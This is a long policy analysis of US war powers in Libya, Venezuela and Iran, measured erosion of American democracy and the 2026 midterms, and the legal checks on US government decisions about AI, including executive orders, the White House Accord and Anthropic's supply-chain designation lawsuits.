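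In 2011 Barack Obama joined a NATO air campaign in Libya that lasted more than seven months. When the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out, Harold Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer, argued that American forces were not engaged in "hostilities" because the mission was limited, no American ground troops were fighting, and Libyan forces had little chance of hitting any Americans. In April 2018 Trump attacked three Syrian chemical weapons sites, together with Britain and France. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that he could do so without Congress's approval, because deterring chemical weapons served a national interest and a single round of missile strikes was too limited to be a war.

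The 60-day limit is irrelevant to most short operations. *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (Just Security, 2026), written by former government lawyers, reviews nearly forty operations that presidents reported as defence, protection or rescue. Thirty of them ended within two days, before the first report to Congress was due.

### Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a night raid on his compound in Caracas and took him to New York for trial. The Office of Legal Counsel had approved the plan on 23 December. According to the Associated Press report *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026), the office concluded that the raid would serve important national interests and would not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Members of the House Republican Policy Committee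 defended the raid as law enforcement, saying that soldiers had protected the officers who carried out an arrest warrant.

The lawyers relied heavily on a 1989 opinion by William Barr, then head of the same office, according to the California television station KEYT. They noted that they had not judged the threat from Maduro sufficient to justify an attack on Venezuela itself. Critics at Just Security point out that the lawyers left the key judgement to Trump, because their opinion concluded only that he "likely could" decide that the raid fell short of war. *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela*, also published by Just Security, argues that removing another country's leader needed Congress's approval even under the office's test. This seems right about the aim of the operation, but the test also depends on how long the fighting lasts, and the raid was short.

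A resolution to restrain Trump in Venezuela narrowly failed in Congress, according to PolitiFact.

### Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, when Trump ordered air strikes without asking Congress. In June 2025 he had also bombed three Iranian nuclear sites without Congress's approval, but that attack lasted a day. He has relied on his authority as commander-in-chief for the strikes and a naval blockade.

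In March, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution to restrain Trump (JURIST, *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran*, 2026), and the House rejected one the next day. On 30 April, just before the 60-day limit ran out, the Senate rejected another by 50 votes to 47. Trump then wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities had "terminated" because of a ceasefire he had ordered on 7 April, according to the radio station WFMD (2026). The blockade and occasional fighting continued.

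Congressional support for the war weakened after the deadline. Anderson attributes this to the war's unpopularity, the missed deadline, and the success of Trump-backed challengers against sitting Republicans. A legislator who has already lost a primary has less to fear from the president. On 3 June the House voted 215 to 208 for a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw from the hostilities. The Senate followed on 23 June by 50 to 48, with four Republicans in favour, as Michigan Public's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026) reports. It was the first time both houses had passed such a measure under the 1973 law.

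A White House official told Al-Monitor (2026) that the vote had no legal force and had succeeded only because two Republicans were absent. A joint resolution, which would have been binding if Trump had signed it or Congress had overridden his veto, failed in the Senate the next day. According to Common Dreams' *If Congress Can No Longer Stop an Unauthorized War* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the war, two senators changed sides after Trump confronted Republicans at a private lunch.

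In mid-June, American and Iranian negotiators signed a memorandum extending the ceasefire, but by mid-July Trump had declared it over and resumed the bombing. The administration appeared to treat the renewed bombing as a new war with its own 60-day limit, an approach that earlier administrations of both parties had also used. If a president can restart the 60-day count after each pause, the limit barely restricts a war fought in separate strikes.

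The courts have given opponents of the war little help. On 24 September an Iranian-American group, NIAC Action, asked a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional, though it did not at first ask the judge to stop the fighting. Courts have usually dismissed such cases, including those over Kosovo and Libya, because the plaintiffs lacked standing or because judges thought the dispute belonged to the elected branches, according to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*. Anderson thinks the resolution that both houses passed could improve the chances of a challenge, since some judges have suggested they might step in once Congress and the president openly disagree.

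On 3 November the Republicans lost both houses of Congress, which will change hands in January. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war. The Senate still rejected another resolution on 19 November, by 51 to 48 (Weiss 2026, *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump's authority to launch further Iran strikes*). Anderson calculates in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026) that even the new Democratic majorities will be too small to override a veto.

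Congress has a better chance of restraining a president if it attaches conditions to money he needs. Funding bans helped to end the bombing of Cambodia in 1973. According to Fakti.bg's *Senate Democrats Seek to Halt Funding for War with Iran* (2026), three Democratic senators have drafted a ban on spending for unauthorised attacks on Iran. They could attach it to the bill needed to keep the government open after 11 December. Susan Collins, a Republican, has said she is open to reasonable restrictions. A president can veto a spending bill too, but part of the government would then shut down.

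### How much of this is new

US presidents have long fought large wars without a vote in Congress. Harry Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without one, and more than 36,000 Americans died there. George H. W. Bush invaded Panama in 1989 and captured its ruler, Manuel Noriega. Bill Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, although his lawyers could cite money Congress had approved for the campaign. A foreign government studying this record before 2025 would not have expected Congress or the courts to stop a determined president from using force.

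The Trump administration has gone further than earlier ones in three ways. Trump has stretched the idea of limited force to cover months of air strikes and a blockade, which earlier administrations' lawyers would have struggled to fit within their own test. He is the first president to continue a war after both houses voted under the 1973 law to end it, though his lawyers have a good argument that the vote did not bind him. Senior officials also dismiss the whole law. Rubio has called it "unconstitutional, 100%", whereas earlier presidents usually objected to parts of it while claiming to act consistently with it.

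Congress is partly responsible for this. By 24 September the Senate had voted on fourteen such resolutions and approved two. If enough Republicans had voted to override a veto, the war could have ended lawfully within weeks. Legislators had also deferred to presidents of their own party in earlier wars, and it is hard to tell how much of Republicans' deference in 2026 came from agreement with Trump and how much from fear of him.

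### A promise not to attack

The Iran war unfolded slowly enough for Congress to hold more than twenty votes on it. A secret attack that used AI to disable a rival's nuclear command network might last an hour, and the president could report it to Congress two days later. The president might not need to treat it as hostilities, because Koh's argument about Libya depended largely on the low risk to American forces, and a software attack would put none of them at risk. Proposals to reform war powers for AI-derived weapons are meant to close this gap.

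In a covert action, the government hides its role. A president must approve each one in writing and inform the intelligence committees of Congress, or in exceptional cases only eight senior members, but does not need their consent. Since 2018 the law has treated most secret military cyber operations as ordinary military activity, which exempts them from these rules. The Defense Department must instead notify the armed services committees within 48 hours after a sensitive operation.

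Congress would also have less financial leverage over an operation that used AI systems the government had already bought, because the operation might need no new money. Congress has leverage over the Iran war because the war is so expensive, costing about $25 billion by the end of April.

Voters punished the president's party over the Iran war, so the evidence for a domestic penalty is stronger than Patell and Guest's doubts suggest. But that war was long and expensive, and voters might have welcomed a quick success against a rival. Trump cannot run again, and he said the day after the election that he would make the same choice. Opposing the war did not protect Republicans either. Four of the five House Republicans who backed a September resolution against the war and faced voters in November lost their seats.

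Congress seems more likely to defend US commitments to allies than to rivals. Lebanon24's *صلاحيات الحرب* (2026), an Arabic summary of an article on the American defence website War on the Rocks, says that legislators tend to tolerate presidents who use force to uphold American dominance and resist those who seem to retreat from it. They have tried to obstruct troop withdrawals from Germany and South Korea, and they passed the NATO law. If the pattern holds, Congress might defend a promise to share AI with allies but do little to defend a promise of restraint towards China.

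A rival therefore had little legal protection against an American attack before 2025, and it has lost less of that protection since then than the scale of the Iran war might suggest. The weaker position of officials who might have refused to carry out such an attack, or reported it, probably matters more to the rival.

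## Has American democracy eroded, and is the change lasting?

Researchers who survey experts to score American democracy recorded a steep fall in those scores in 2025, and one group has since recorded a partial recovery. In November 2026 the president's party lost both houses of Congress in an election that went more smoothly than many experts had feared.

### How far the scores fell

V-Dem scores 179 countries from 0 to 1 on its Liberal Democracy Index. For most of the underlying indicators, five or more experts on a country each answer a set question, such as how much the government censors the media. A statistical model combines their answers and adjusts for some experts rating more harshly than others. The score describes the country on 31 December.

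Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, describe two parts of the index. The electoral part, $E$, covers voting, parties, free expression and the media. The liberal part, $L$, covers checks by the legislature and the courts, the rule of law and civil liberties. V-Dem combines them as follows:

$$0.25\,E^{1.585} + 0.25\,L + 0.5\,E^{1.585}L.$$

The last term means that a country needs both parts to score well.

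V-Dem's score for American democracy fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, by far the largest one-year drop in a US record that starts in 1789. It was also about three times the next-largest drop in any country that year. Of more than 25,000 yearly scores for all countries, only 36 show a bigger drop from the year before, and the biggest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded. The United States now ranks 51st, down from 20th according to *Hope in a Time of Democratic Decline*, a Common Dreams opinion piece. V-Dem puts the 2025 score between 0.51 and 0.62 with 68 percent confidence. Even the top of that range is well below the 2024 score, so the fall itself is more certain than its size or the country's exact rank.

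The indicators that fell most measure oversight of the executive by bodies outside the legislature, the legislature's willingness to investigate executive wrongdoing, media censorship, and academic and cultural freedom. Nord and colleagues calculate that legislative constraints fell by a third, to their lowest level in over a century.

V-Dem's indicators of how well the country runs its elections hardly changed in 2025, but experts score most of them only in election years, so those figures repeat the 2024 scores. The electoral part of the index still fell from 0.84 to 0.74, because it also covers free expression and the media. Based on the index's formula, the liberal part must have fallen from about 0.89 to 0.74. If only one part had fallen, the overall index would have dropped to about 0.65, so each part accounts for roughly half the decline.

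Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, uses a simpler method. Several times a year it asks hundreds of colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average stayed between 60 and 70 throughout Trump's first term and Biden's presidency, according to the group's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency*. It was 67 in November 2024 and fell to 53 by April 2025, the lowest the group has recorded. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the average was back to 60 in July 2026, when 568 experts took part.

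That rating is about the same as the low point of Trump's first term and still below any rating under Biden. The experts recently gave Mexico 60, Poland 63 and Britain 83. In July, 55 percent of them thought the United States had free and fair elections with only moderate checks on those in power, while 41 percent thought its elections were unfair and the checks weak. Bright Line Watch (2026) surveyed another 492 experts in early October, before the midterms, and still described ratings as having partially rebounded. V-Dem's latest score is for the end of 2025, so it would not reflect any recovery in 2026.

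### Do experts exaggerate?

Other organisations recorded a much smaller decline in 2025. The table draws on figures collected in Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* (2026).

| Score | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Freedom House, an American research group (0 to 100) | 89 | 83 | 84 | 81 |
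| Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) | 7.98 | 7.92 | 7.85 | 7.65 |

V-Dem's score for the United States fell by 18 percent of its scale in 2025, Freedom House's by 3 percent and the Economist Intelligence Unit's by 2 percent. Between November 2024 and the following winter, Bright Line Watch's average fell by 9 percent of its scale. The declines differ partly because the scores count different things. Freedom House adds up 25 questions on political rights and civil liberties, so a country loses only a few points if its Congress stops investigating the president.

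International IDEA, an intergovernmental body in Stockholm, found American democracy at its lowest level in 50 years, with declines in nearly half of 30 indicators (WYSO's *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (2026)). IDEA's measures rely heavily on V-Dem's data, so this is not fully independent confirmation of V-Dem's findings.

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned expert scores in general in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They collected indicators that need little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections and whether leaders get around term limits, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade, although expert scores had fallen. They suggested that experts may have become gloomier as news coverage of backsliding grew. They accepted that leaders might have switched to subtler methods that only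 experts would notice, but thought the existing evidence did not show this.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that the objective indicators cover only part of democracy, and that tests of V-Dem's data showed little sign that experts had become harsher. Political scientist Michael Miller argued that Little and Meng's approach works especially badly for democracies. An elected leader can weaken a court or an audit office for years before losing or winning an election by an unusual margin.

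The dispute is mainly about the world as a whole, and V-Dem's own researchers describe the world differently depending on whether they measure by country or by person. The steering committee's statement on the 2026 data says that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. *Democracy Report 2026*, which carries a notice that its authors alone are responsible for its views, opens with the claim that democracy is back to 1978 levels for the average person. Both can be true because several very large countries have declined, which lowers the average person's score more than the average country's. The average country's score has dropped 10 percent from its 2012 peak, and the average person's has dropped 30 percent from its 2003 peak.

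A worldwide change of mood among experts cannot easily explain the American result, since it would also have lowered other countries' scores, most of which barely changed in 2025. A change among experts on the United States is harder to rule out. V-Dem's score for the country fell in the first year of each of Trump's terms, from 0.83 to 0.75 in 2017 and from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025. It stayed level in Barack Obama's first year and rose slightly in Biden's, although their party, like Trump's, controlled both houses of Congress. Either weaker checks on the presidency under Trump or experts' dislike of him could explain this pattern.

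Someone who accepts unitary executive theory can object more specifically that the scores count lawful presidential control as decline. V-Dem lowers a country's score when bodies outside the legislature oversee the executive less. If the Constitution gives the president control of those bodies, using that control is not undemocratic. V-Dem's experts may have lowered the United States' score for dismissals like that of Rebecca Slaughter, which the Supreme Court upheld six months after the period they were scoring. At least three-quarters of Bright Line Watch's experts see that ruling as a threat to democracy. Most American political scientists are to the left of the public, and opinions of American democracy differ by party, with Republicans rating it 59 and Democrats 50 in July.

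The objection is a good one for agency heads, and it is a reason for caution about the exact size of the drop in V-Dem's score. But it doesn't cover media censorship, academic freedom or a Congress that stops investigating. The case that several checks have weakened also does not depend on expert scores, because the inspectors general did lose their jobs and the foreign-aid money did lapse.

### The midterms as a test

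The Democrats won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 228 of the 435 House seats, according to an early count in *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins* (The American Conservative). Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century (Sides and Lee 2026, *What the midterm showed about American democracy*).

The administration had tried to centralise voter lists and restrict postal voting, and the Justice Department had tried to obtain states' voter rolls. In July Trump dismissed the last three members of the commission that certifies voting systems, according to Issue One's *2026 election health check*. Republican states redrew their congressional districts mid-decade, which the party expected to bring it 15 seats. Open Canada's *A Huge Vote Against Trump* attributes the failure of this plan partly to California redrawing its own map to help the Democrats, and partly to the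 Republican maps' assumption that Hispanic voters would support the party as they had in 2024.

Robert Shapiro, a political scientist at Columbia University, told Willard (2026) in *After the 'blue wave,' what is the state of American democracy?* that the main safeguard was state control of elections under the Constitution. To falsify a national result, a president would need the cooperation of thousands of local officials, some from the other party. Steven Levitsky, who studies authoritarian governments at Harvard, also credits the lawyers who challenged Trump's measures and the judges who blocked many of them.

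Trump first said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results of the 2026 midterms, but he has since retreated from that and again alleged cheating without evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms 'free and fair'* (2026). In the poll it reports, two-thirds of Americans thought the midterms were free and fair, up from 49 percent who had expected them to be. The share rose from 55 to 93 percent among Democrats and fell from 55 to 46 percent among Republicans. Even so, 81 percent of people who voted for Republican candidates were confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately (Van Green, *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, 2026).

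The more alarming predictions were mostly wrong. According to Brendan Nyhan, a director of Bright Line Watch, experts in its pre-election survey widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the legitimacy of the results (Langfitt 2026, *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*). In October, 70 percent of Americans doubted that Trump would accept the outcome (Truthout, *Poll*). Most prominent Republicans accepted the results quickly, and Trump reversed his position after the losing candidates had conceded.

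Forecasts of whether the system would hold were more accurate. In *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere* (Rakich 2026), the experts thought federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn a result. The disruption did not happen. Political scientist Frances Lee, who had predicted in September that the midterm would be normal, said afterwards that she had not been optimistic enough. Opinion polls predicted the winner but understated the Democrats' lead, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results*.

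Bright Line Watch already adjusts some of its experts' predictions because they have a record of being too pessimistic. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the group's experts to rate American democracy at 51 by the end of 2026, which would be a new low. Two AI forecasting systems predicted 56. After an orderly election, 51 looks too low.

*On Those Dire 'Death of Democracy' Predictions* (2026), published by the conservative website The Patriot Post, mocked a New York Times article for expressing relief that its worst fears might have been overblown. The result is also awkward for Levitsky and his colleague Lucan Way, who had written a month earlier that the United States had crossed into competitive authoritarianism, in which elections are real but the government tilts them in its own favour. It does not refute them, though, because such governments sometimes lose, as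 Orbán's did in April.

The Democrats won decisively, which Nyhan thinks made the result hard to deny. The election therefore doesn't show what Trump or his party would have done if control of the Senate had depended on a few thousand postal votes in one state. Nyhan also thinks voters were reacting mostly to the economy and the war in Iran, although The American Conservative says exit polls ranked the state of democracy as the second most important issue.

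The election also mainly tested the parts of American democracy that V-Dem had already judged stable. It shows that a president can still lose control of Congress, which matters a great deal, but does not restore an inspector general or a trade commissioner to office. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which covers July to mid-October, rated elections "under pressure" but reserved its most serious warning for government accountability and the media.

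### What the new Congress can do

When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to call hearings and subpoena testimony and documents. This is the quickest way to reverse the decline in congressional investigations that V-Dem's experts recorded. But the committees cannot easily force the administration to comply. If an official refuses, the House can ask the Justice Department, which the president controls, to prosecute, or it can sue, which takes time. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, about the president's attempts to obstruct an investigation. He testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

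Congress has more control over money, because either house can block new funding by refusing to pass a spending bill. Refusing money is more reliable than ordering a president to spend it, since Trump was able to let foreign aid funding lapse in 2025. But a July 2025 law already provides about $150 billion for defence and somewhat more for immigration enforcement over several years, so those programmes could continue for some time without new money.

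The Senate can reject the president's nominees by a simple majority. Presidents can often put an acting official into a vacant post, but not on a court or the Federal Reserve's board. If Trump removes Lisa Cook from the Fed's board, a Democratic Senate can reject his choice to replace her, which gives him less reason to remove her.

The Democratic majority in Congress cannot change the law on its own. With 54 senators, the Democrats are six short of the 60 they need to end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto would take the votes of 13 Republican senators and about 60 Republican representatives. The House can impeach the president by a simple majority, but removing him takes 67 senators. The Senate has acquitted Trump twice, and in 2021 only seven Republicans voted to convict.

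In a survey taken the week after the election, eight in ten Americans thought Trump would fail to get his programmes through Congress over the next few years (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green 2026, *In Wake of Democrats’ Midterm Victory*). They are probably right, but a president does not need new legislation to dismiss a commissioner, leave an agreement or order an air strike.

V-Dem's score did not recover the last time Democrats won the House during a Trump presidency. It was 0.74 in 2018, before they took over, 0.74 in 2019 and 0.73 in 2020. They now also have the Senate, which gives them control over appointments, but the precedent is a reason not to expect much from a change of majority alone.

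### Expectations for 2032

In July Bright Line Watch asked its experts how they would rate American democracy in 2032 under three outcomes of the 2028 presidential election. They expected a rating of 72 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins. A rating of 72 would be higher than the one before Trump returned to office, and 49 would be lower than any the group has recorded.

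If a foreign government gives the Democrats a 50 percent chance, a Trump-endorsed Republican 40 percent and another Republican 10 percent, the expected rating is about 62, close to the July figure. But none of the three outcomes has a rating near 62, so a government that planned around the average would be preparing for conditions the experts do not expect.

The experts' record of pessimism and their dislike of Trump are reasons to discount the 49. A Trump-endorsed candidate might also win because the administration had tilted the election, so the experts may be rating the conditions that would produce his victory as well as the damage he would do afterwards. They also answered before the midterms. On average, they gave a 65 percent probability to free and fair elections with moderate or strong checks in 2032, 27 percent to unfair elections with weak checks, and 8 percent to a system in which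 voters cannot remove those in power.

The strongest reason to expect lasting change is that only a later Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment could remove the president's power to dismiss agency heads. A Democrat who takes office in 2029 will find agencies full of Trump's appointees, and will have an obvious reason to use the power before considering limits on it.

Staffing could recover faster than the law, but it would still take years. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, believes that Trump's attempt to build an autocracy is now winding down, but he also describes purges in the armed forces, the State Department, the FBI and the Justice Department (McFaul, *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*). The federal cybersecurity agency has lost many of its staff and sent more than a thousand others to immigration enforcement, according to Issue One. A new administration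 can reopen the jobs, but it cannot quickly replace people with fifteen years' experience or persuade new hires that the next president will not dismiss them.

American democracy recovered only partly after Trump's first term, according to two indices. V-Dem's score for the United States fell from 0.83 in 2016 to 0.73 in 2020, rose to 0.79 in 2023, then slipped to 0.75. Freedom House's score had dropped six points by 2020 and regained only one by 2024. In other countries, according to IDEA researchers, nine in ten recoveries are followed by another decline within five years.

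One argument for recovery is the rise in Bright Line Watch's ratings, which began before the midterms and so cannot be a reaction to them. Levitsky expects further attempts to weaken democracy but thinks they will be less successful, because Trump is weaker, Congress can constrain him, and some Republicans will begin to desert him. The public has also become less tolerant of bending the rules. Approval of mid-decade redistricting for party advantage fell from 30 percent in September 2025 to 20 percent in July 2026, and from 52 to 34 percent among Republicans. Majorities in both parties want states, not the federal government, to run elections.

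Congress has also rebuilt checks before. After Watergate it passed the laws on war powers and impoundment, and in 1978 Jimmy Carter signed the law that created inspectors general across the federal government, accepting more scrutiny of his own administration. Presidents have since found ways around all three laws. Democrats also had far larger majorities in the 1970s than they will have in January, and the Supreme Court was more willing to let Congress limit the president.

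The checks that depend on elections therefore have the best chance of recovering soon, but they can weaken again just as quickly after the next election. Independent regulators and officials protected from removal were supposed to outlast any single election. Their recovery depends on a president who will give up power, judges who will allow it, and experienced people willing to return.

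## Which checks apply to American decisions about AI?

No federal statute sets general rules for frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. The president and his staff make most of the government's decisions about these models. They act either through executive orders, which direct officials, or through laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as buying military equipment or controlling exports. Judges can check the president much more when he relies on a law, because its wording limits him.

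### Orders, an accord and a task force

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invites AI companies to let the government examine their models before release. The director of the National Security Agency, the military's codebreaking and electronic spying agency, decides which models the review covers, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or give anyone a right to sue the government.

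Trump had rejected an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, and the final order is a scaled-back version.

Companies may still find it hard to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration has separately required Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies that want government contracts or export licences also have good reason to volunteer. Outsiders cannot easily judge how the review works, because the tests are classified and officials have not published their rulebook, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping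 its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

A later president could cancel the order in a day. Joe Biden's main AI order, from October 2023, assigned some similar tasks, and Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page document that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee this work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the Accord does not support making these steps law immediately and says only that doing so may make sense "over time".

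The Accord has some indirect legal force. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a company that breaks its public commitments could face a case for deceiving customers or, if it is publicly traded, for misleading investors. But all four steps concern what companies do, so none limits how the government uses AI.

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells officials to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The order has no penalties and places no duties on private parties. Trump also told his science adviser to propose a new legal definition by late November. The definition could matter more than the name, because a narrower one would take some systems out of the reach of existing laws. Only Congress can enact a new definition.

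On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report to Trump and his chief of staff on AI's risks and opportunities. Under its charter, the group is to plan for AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", according to Riley (2026) in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*. The Hindustan Times reports that the charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

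| Decision | What a court could do | What a later president could do | What a statute could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order on model review | Very little, since companies may decline and the order creates no right to sue | Revoke it | Make the review compulsory, or end it |
| Accord | Hear a case that a company misled customers or investors | Ignore it, though companies could keep to it | Turn the four steps into law |
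| Executive Order 14434 | Very little, since it has no penalties | Revoke it | Change the legal definition of AI |
| Super Intelligence Force | Very little, since it only advises the president | Dissolve it, as Trump also could | Create a permanent body with its own powers |

### A regulator inside the task force

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is well placed to punish a company for breaking the Accord, because federal law lets it act against deceptive business practices. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Four days later Trump put the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, on the Force, where he is one of three vice chairs.

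If one of the six companies falsely told the public that an outside auditor checks its models, FTC staff could gather evidence, but the commissioners would have to vote to bring a case. The president can now dismiss commissioners at will, and one of them, Ferguson, also helps run a group that answers to the president and has instructions to prevent overregulation.

If the commissioners did nothing, a court would be unlikely to overrule them. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's refusal to enforce a law. The FTC's statute gives customers no right to sue, so they would have to use state consumer laws or wait for a state attorney general to act.

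Commissioners who know Trump can dismiss them may avoid cases he would dislike, or pursue a company that has angered him, even if he never intervenes. The company would then depend mainly on judges for protection, since the agency would have to prove its case.

A reasonable defence of Ferguson's two jobs is that the head of an agency investigating the industry knows things that intelligence and defence officials do not. Direct presidential control also does not always stop enforcement. The president has long been able to fire the Justice Department's leaders, yet the department sued Google for monopolising internet search in 2020 under Trump and won in 2024 under Biden.

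Even a fully independent FTC would give foreign governments only limited protection. It can act against American companies that deceive foreign customers, but it has no authority over the president or the armed forces. If a president ordered companies to cut off an ally's access to AI systems, the FTC could not block the order.

### A supplier that refused

A company can also restrain the government by refusing to sell its systems for certain uses. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission for "all lawful use", according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

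On 27 February 2026, after talks failed, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. His department gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and has so far won one case and lost the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. The law behind it covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that description. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert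 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Her permanent injunction was still in place in mid-October, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated its product when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. He also found that Hegseth acted because contract talks failed, not because of anything the company said in public. The two courts therefore disagree about why Hegseth acted.

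Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

The government can keep excluding Anthropic under the law that the D.C. Circuit considered. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in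 three major cases since 2018.

The war in Iran, which began the day after Trump and Hegseth's announcement, helped the government in court. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the court accepted urgency as a reason for the government to act before Anthropic could respond. Howell and colleagues' model predicts this kind of deference in emergencies. Trump had started the war without asking Congress, so his disputed use of war powers made the designation easier to defend.

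The government has a serious argument. Soldiers need to know that a system will work when they rely on it, and Katsas thought the department reasonably feared that a system using Claude might fail. Voters can also hold elected officials responsible for military decisions, but not Anthropic's directors. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and another vice chair of the Force, welcomed the ruling because it would keep private companies' opinions out of the chain of command.

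But a refusal built into a model blocks the act itself, and such checks can work even when the stakes are too high for punishment to deter a leader. If the department can exclude any supplier that insists on limits, only suppliers that accept every lawful use will remain. The law would then be the only limit, and it does little to stop a president from attacking a foreign country's computer systems. Anthropic's conditions did not forbid such an attack, so the ruling does little direct harm to a rival state. But other companies can see the price of refusing, which Anthropic puts at billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

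### Who gets the computing capacity

Hegseth had also threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of others. He chose the supply-chain laws instead that February, so no judge had to decide whether the act could force a company to lift restrictions on a model. Anthropic could have argued that the act lets the government have its orders filled first but cannot make a company sell a different product. The government could have answered that Claude with fewer contract terms is still the same product.

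The Defense Production Act matters more to a promise to share computing capacity with allies. In 2021 the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, complained that American priority orders for pandemic supplies were holding up materials it needed. The Biden administration later sent some of the materials to India. A president who used the act for AI could lawfully make allies wait behind American buyers. He could also use it to keep the promise, because the act's definition of national defence includes some aid to foreign countries. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which gives Congress a regular chance to narrow them.

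Export controls give the president similar power. In January 2025 Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule giving eighteen allies and partners largely free access to advanced AI chips while capping exports to most other countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review, so an ally that lost access to chips would have little chance of winning it back in court.

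### State laws and the federal attempt to override them

State governments can enforce AI laws through prosecutors whom the president cannot dismiss. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It protects employees who warn of such dangers and lets the attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's comparable law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois now requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October to vet AI auditors.

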